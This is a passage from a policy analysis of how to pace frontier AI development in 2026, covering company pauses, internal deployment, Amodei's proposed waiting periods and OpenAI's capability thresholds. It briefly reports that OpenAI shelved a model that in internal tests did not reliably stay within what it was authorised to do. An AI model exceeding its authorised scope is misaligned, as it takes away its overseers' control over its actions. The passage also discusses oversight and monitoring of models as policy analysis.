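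Liability law also goes out of date slowly, because a court can ask what a careful developer would have done at the time of the accident, not what legislators expected years before. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied with the safety rules, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. Otherwise, a company could defend itself by pointing to an outdated rule it had followed. But liability applies after the harm has occurred, and no developer could cover the cost of an epidemic.

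Rules that require disclosure tend to last longer. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic did not know what form the risks would take and feared that detailed legislation would create pointless paperwork and miss the real hazards. It instead supported transparency laws, including SB 53, hoping that the evidence would later allow more precise rules. This was a reasonable choice at the time, but it also suited a company that was selling models, and it left governments with few powers to stop a release when the evidence arrived in 2026.

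So a legislature would do well to put duties that will go out of date slowly in the statute, and to put numbers, tests and lists of hazards in a document that officials can change in weeks. Even the duties in the statute need careful definitions, as California's narrow definition of an incident shows.

### Slowing the models to fit the checks

If rule-making can't speed up, developers can release models more slowly. OpenAI slowed down voluntarily in the autumn of 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam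 Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Pretraining had been due to start in November and should now begin in January. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

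Outsiders have trouble telling a safety delay from an ordinary one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site, quotes a critic who thinks Anthropic missed its schedule and called the delay restraint. The article also mentions that Anthropic had disclosed in its October share prospectus that the model would be delayed by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. A company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so the disclosure is better evidence than a blog post, though it doesn't show whether the model would otherwise have been ready in November.

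A six-week pause is long enough for a thorough test. It is longer than the 30 days in the executive order, and at a four-month doubling time, the length of tasks that models can complete grows only about 1.3-fold in that time. But legislators would need about a year to pass a law like SB 53.

Voluntary pauses also depend on what competitors do. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is also nearly as long as a typical lead on Epoch's index. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A developer that pauses alone loses customers to competitors and may not make the public any safer, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI are now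 asking for shared limits.

### Use inside the company

A pause in releases does not stop a developer from using its models internally. Employees can use a new model as soon as it is trained, including to write code and run experiments for the next one. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker. Developers call it recursive self-improvement when a model does most of the work of building its successor. In the full form, no human would take part. Amodei says this is not yet possible but may be soon.

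Release is a late point to start checking a model. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 January and plans to give it to trusted partners on 1 May. Under the executive order, officials could test it from 1 April. Suppose also that research for its successor would have taken 180 days, but using the new model doubles the speed. The developer would finish that research in 90 days and be ready to train the successor on 1 April, the same day officials could start testing the first model.

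Doubling is a plausible assumption. METR, which has been assessing Anthropic from inside the company, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. Freedom Bunker reports that METR compared the current rate with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed perhaps 80% of the increase to AI doing research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

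Few rules apply at this stage. California normally receives summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, and the developer in the example would have finished its research by then. The EU Code requires only lighter tests before release. Companies' own documents may not help much either. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework, which it wrote alongside its older safety policy, has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

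Holding back releases can widen the gap between the models a company has and those the government knows about, if employees keep using the unreleased models. Anthropic partly avoided this by also delaying the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Epoch's index can't show the gap because it ranks models that are already public.

Congress has started to consider internal use. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, the rewritten FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. It will be hard to define when internal use begins, because developers save many intermediate versions of a model during training and try them out constantly. If every trial counted, officials would receive too many notices to handle, and safety researchers would need permission to study a model in order to make it safe.

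### Amodei's proposals of 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law based on five principles. The details below come from Infocom and from Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

1. Developers would assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block unsafe ones.
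3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
4. Developers would wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.
5. An authority could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set levels and its safeguards had not improved to match.

Amodei's changing views show how quickly proposals in this field go out of date. In June, he compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to have the power to block their release. He wrote that stricter measures might become necessary later, but "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." Less than six months later, he proposed limits on training and on companies' internal use of models. Congress would probably still be debating his June proposal even if it had started work on it immediately.

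The fourth principle is the most unusual, and Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. It waits 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on the next model. Work on safety is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker. Research on the next model continues during the wait, but without the new model's help. If the new model makes research s times as fast, a wait of w days delays the successor by w × (1 − 1/s) days, as long as the research isn't finished before the wait ends.

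The table uses the same example as before, with 180 days of research at the old speed.

| Speed of research with the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 90 days | 97 days | 120 days | 135 days |
| 10 times as fast | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |

At today's speeds, Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the successor by a week. The wait matters much more if AI becomes a far better researcher. At ten times the speed, the developer could finish the successor in 18 days without a wait, which would leave no time for anyone to study the new model. With a 90-day wait, it would need 99 days. However good the models become, the research would still take at least 90 days, so evaluators would have about three months with each generation before it helps build the next.

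Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, objects that the waits are "too fast" and that progress could still accelerate dramatically. The table supports him. With a 90-day wait and a tenfold speedup, the research and the wait together take 99 days, instead of 180 at the old speed. The proposal prevents a runaway acceleration within a few weeks, but not a large one over a year or two. To keep the current pace, the wait would have to be as long as the research used to take.

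A waiting period appeals to regulators because they don't have to measure danger, only know when training ended and what the model did afterwards. The company holds that information, so someone has to be able to read its records, which is one use for the embedded evaluators. Regulators would also need to define a new model, because a developer that improved one model a little every week might never trigger the wait. The safety exemption is another possible loophole, because research that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it more useful for everything else.

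OpenAI published its own plan on the same day. It wants developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before they cross each one. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. To measure capability, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next, then:

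perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gave the right fragment of text a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Perplexity keeps falling as models improve, so a series of thresholds could last for years without revision.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists several problems with OpenAI's proposal. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures on internal code that nobody else can see. The plan also includes no penalty for breaking the limits and does not specify who would check compliance. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick, but he wants the limits set by law, whereas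 OpenAI proposes an agreement between companies. Legal limits are more credible, because several companies have weakened or broken voluntary commitments over the past year.

### Objections to pacing

Some critics think no pace is safe if officials decide model by model. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that scientists cannot reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to the tests and to the fifth principle, which both rely on such judgements. It is a weaker objection to the waiting period, which applies whatever the tests find.

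Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. The pause would stop new releases from outpacing the rules. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But the bill would have to get through the same slow Congress, and the permanent ban would need a test for superhuman ability that nobody has written. Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

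That worry applies to his own plan too, since a US law would not slow Chinese laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and never by less than four. A single 90-day wait fits within that lead, but repeated waits might not. In the example with doubled research speed, a 90-day wait lengthens each generation from 90 days to 135, so a developer would make a third less progress. It would lose about four months a year to a rival that got the same help from AI and did not wait, and at that rate a seven-month lead would be gone in under two years. Models with published weights are closer still, at about four months behind the best closed ones since January (Epoch AI).

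Amodei proposes slowing China as well, by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, and protecting American models against theft and distillation. This could work for a while because training depends on chips, but the waiting period would then rely on a separate policy that the government has enforced unevenly. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had been shipped.

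The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI and says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Faster rule-making makes this problem worse, because the public comments, hearings and appeals that slow a rule down also restrain officials. A fixed waiting period gives officials less discretion than a power to approve or refuse, though Amodei would let an agency extend the period.

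Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them in practice. The only federal bill the company has promoted is its much weaker October draft, which would also have overridden some state laws. Amodei now says that federal law should be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. To test whether he means it, Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that the essay describes and asking Anthropic to state publicly whether it supports or opposes it.
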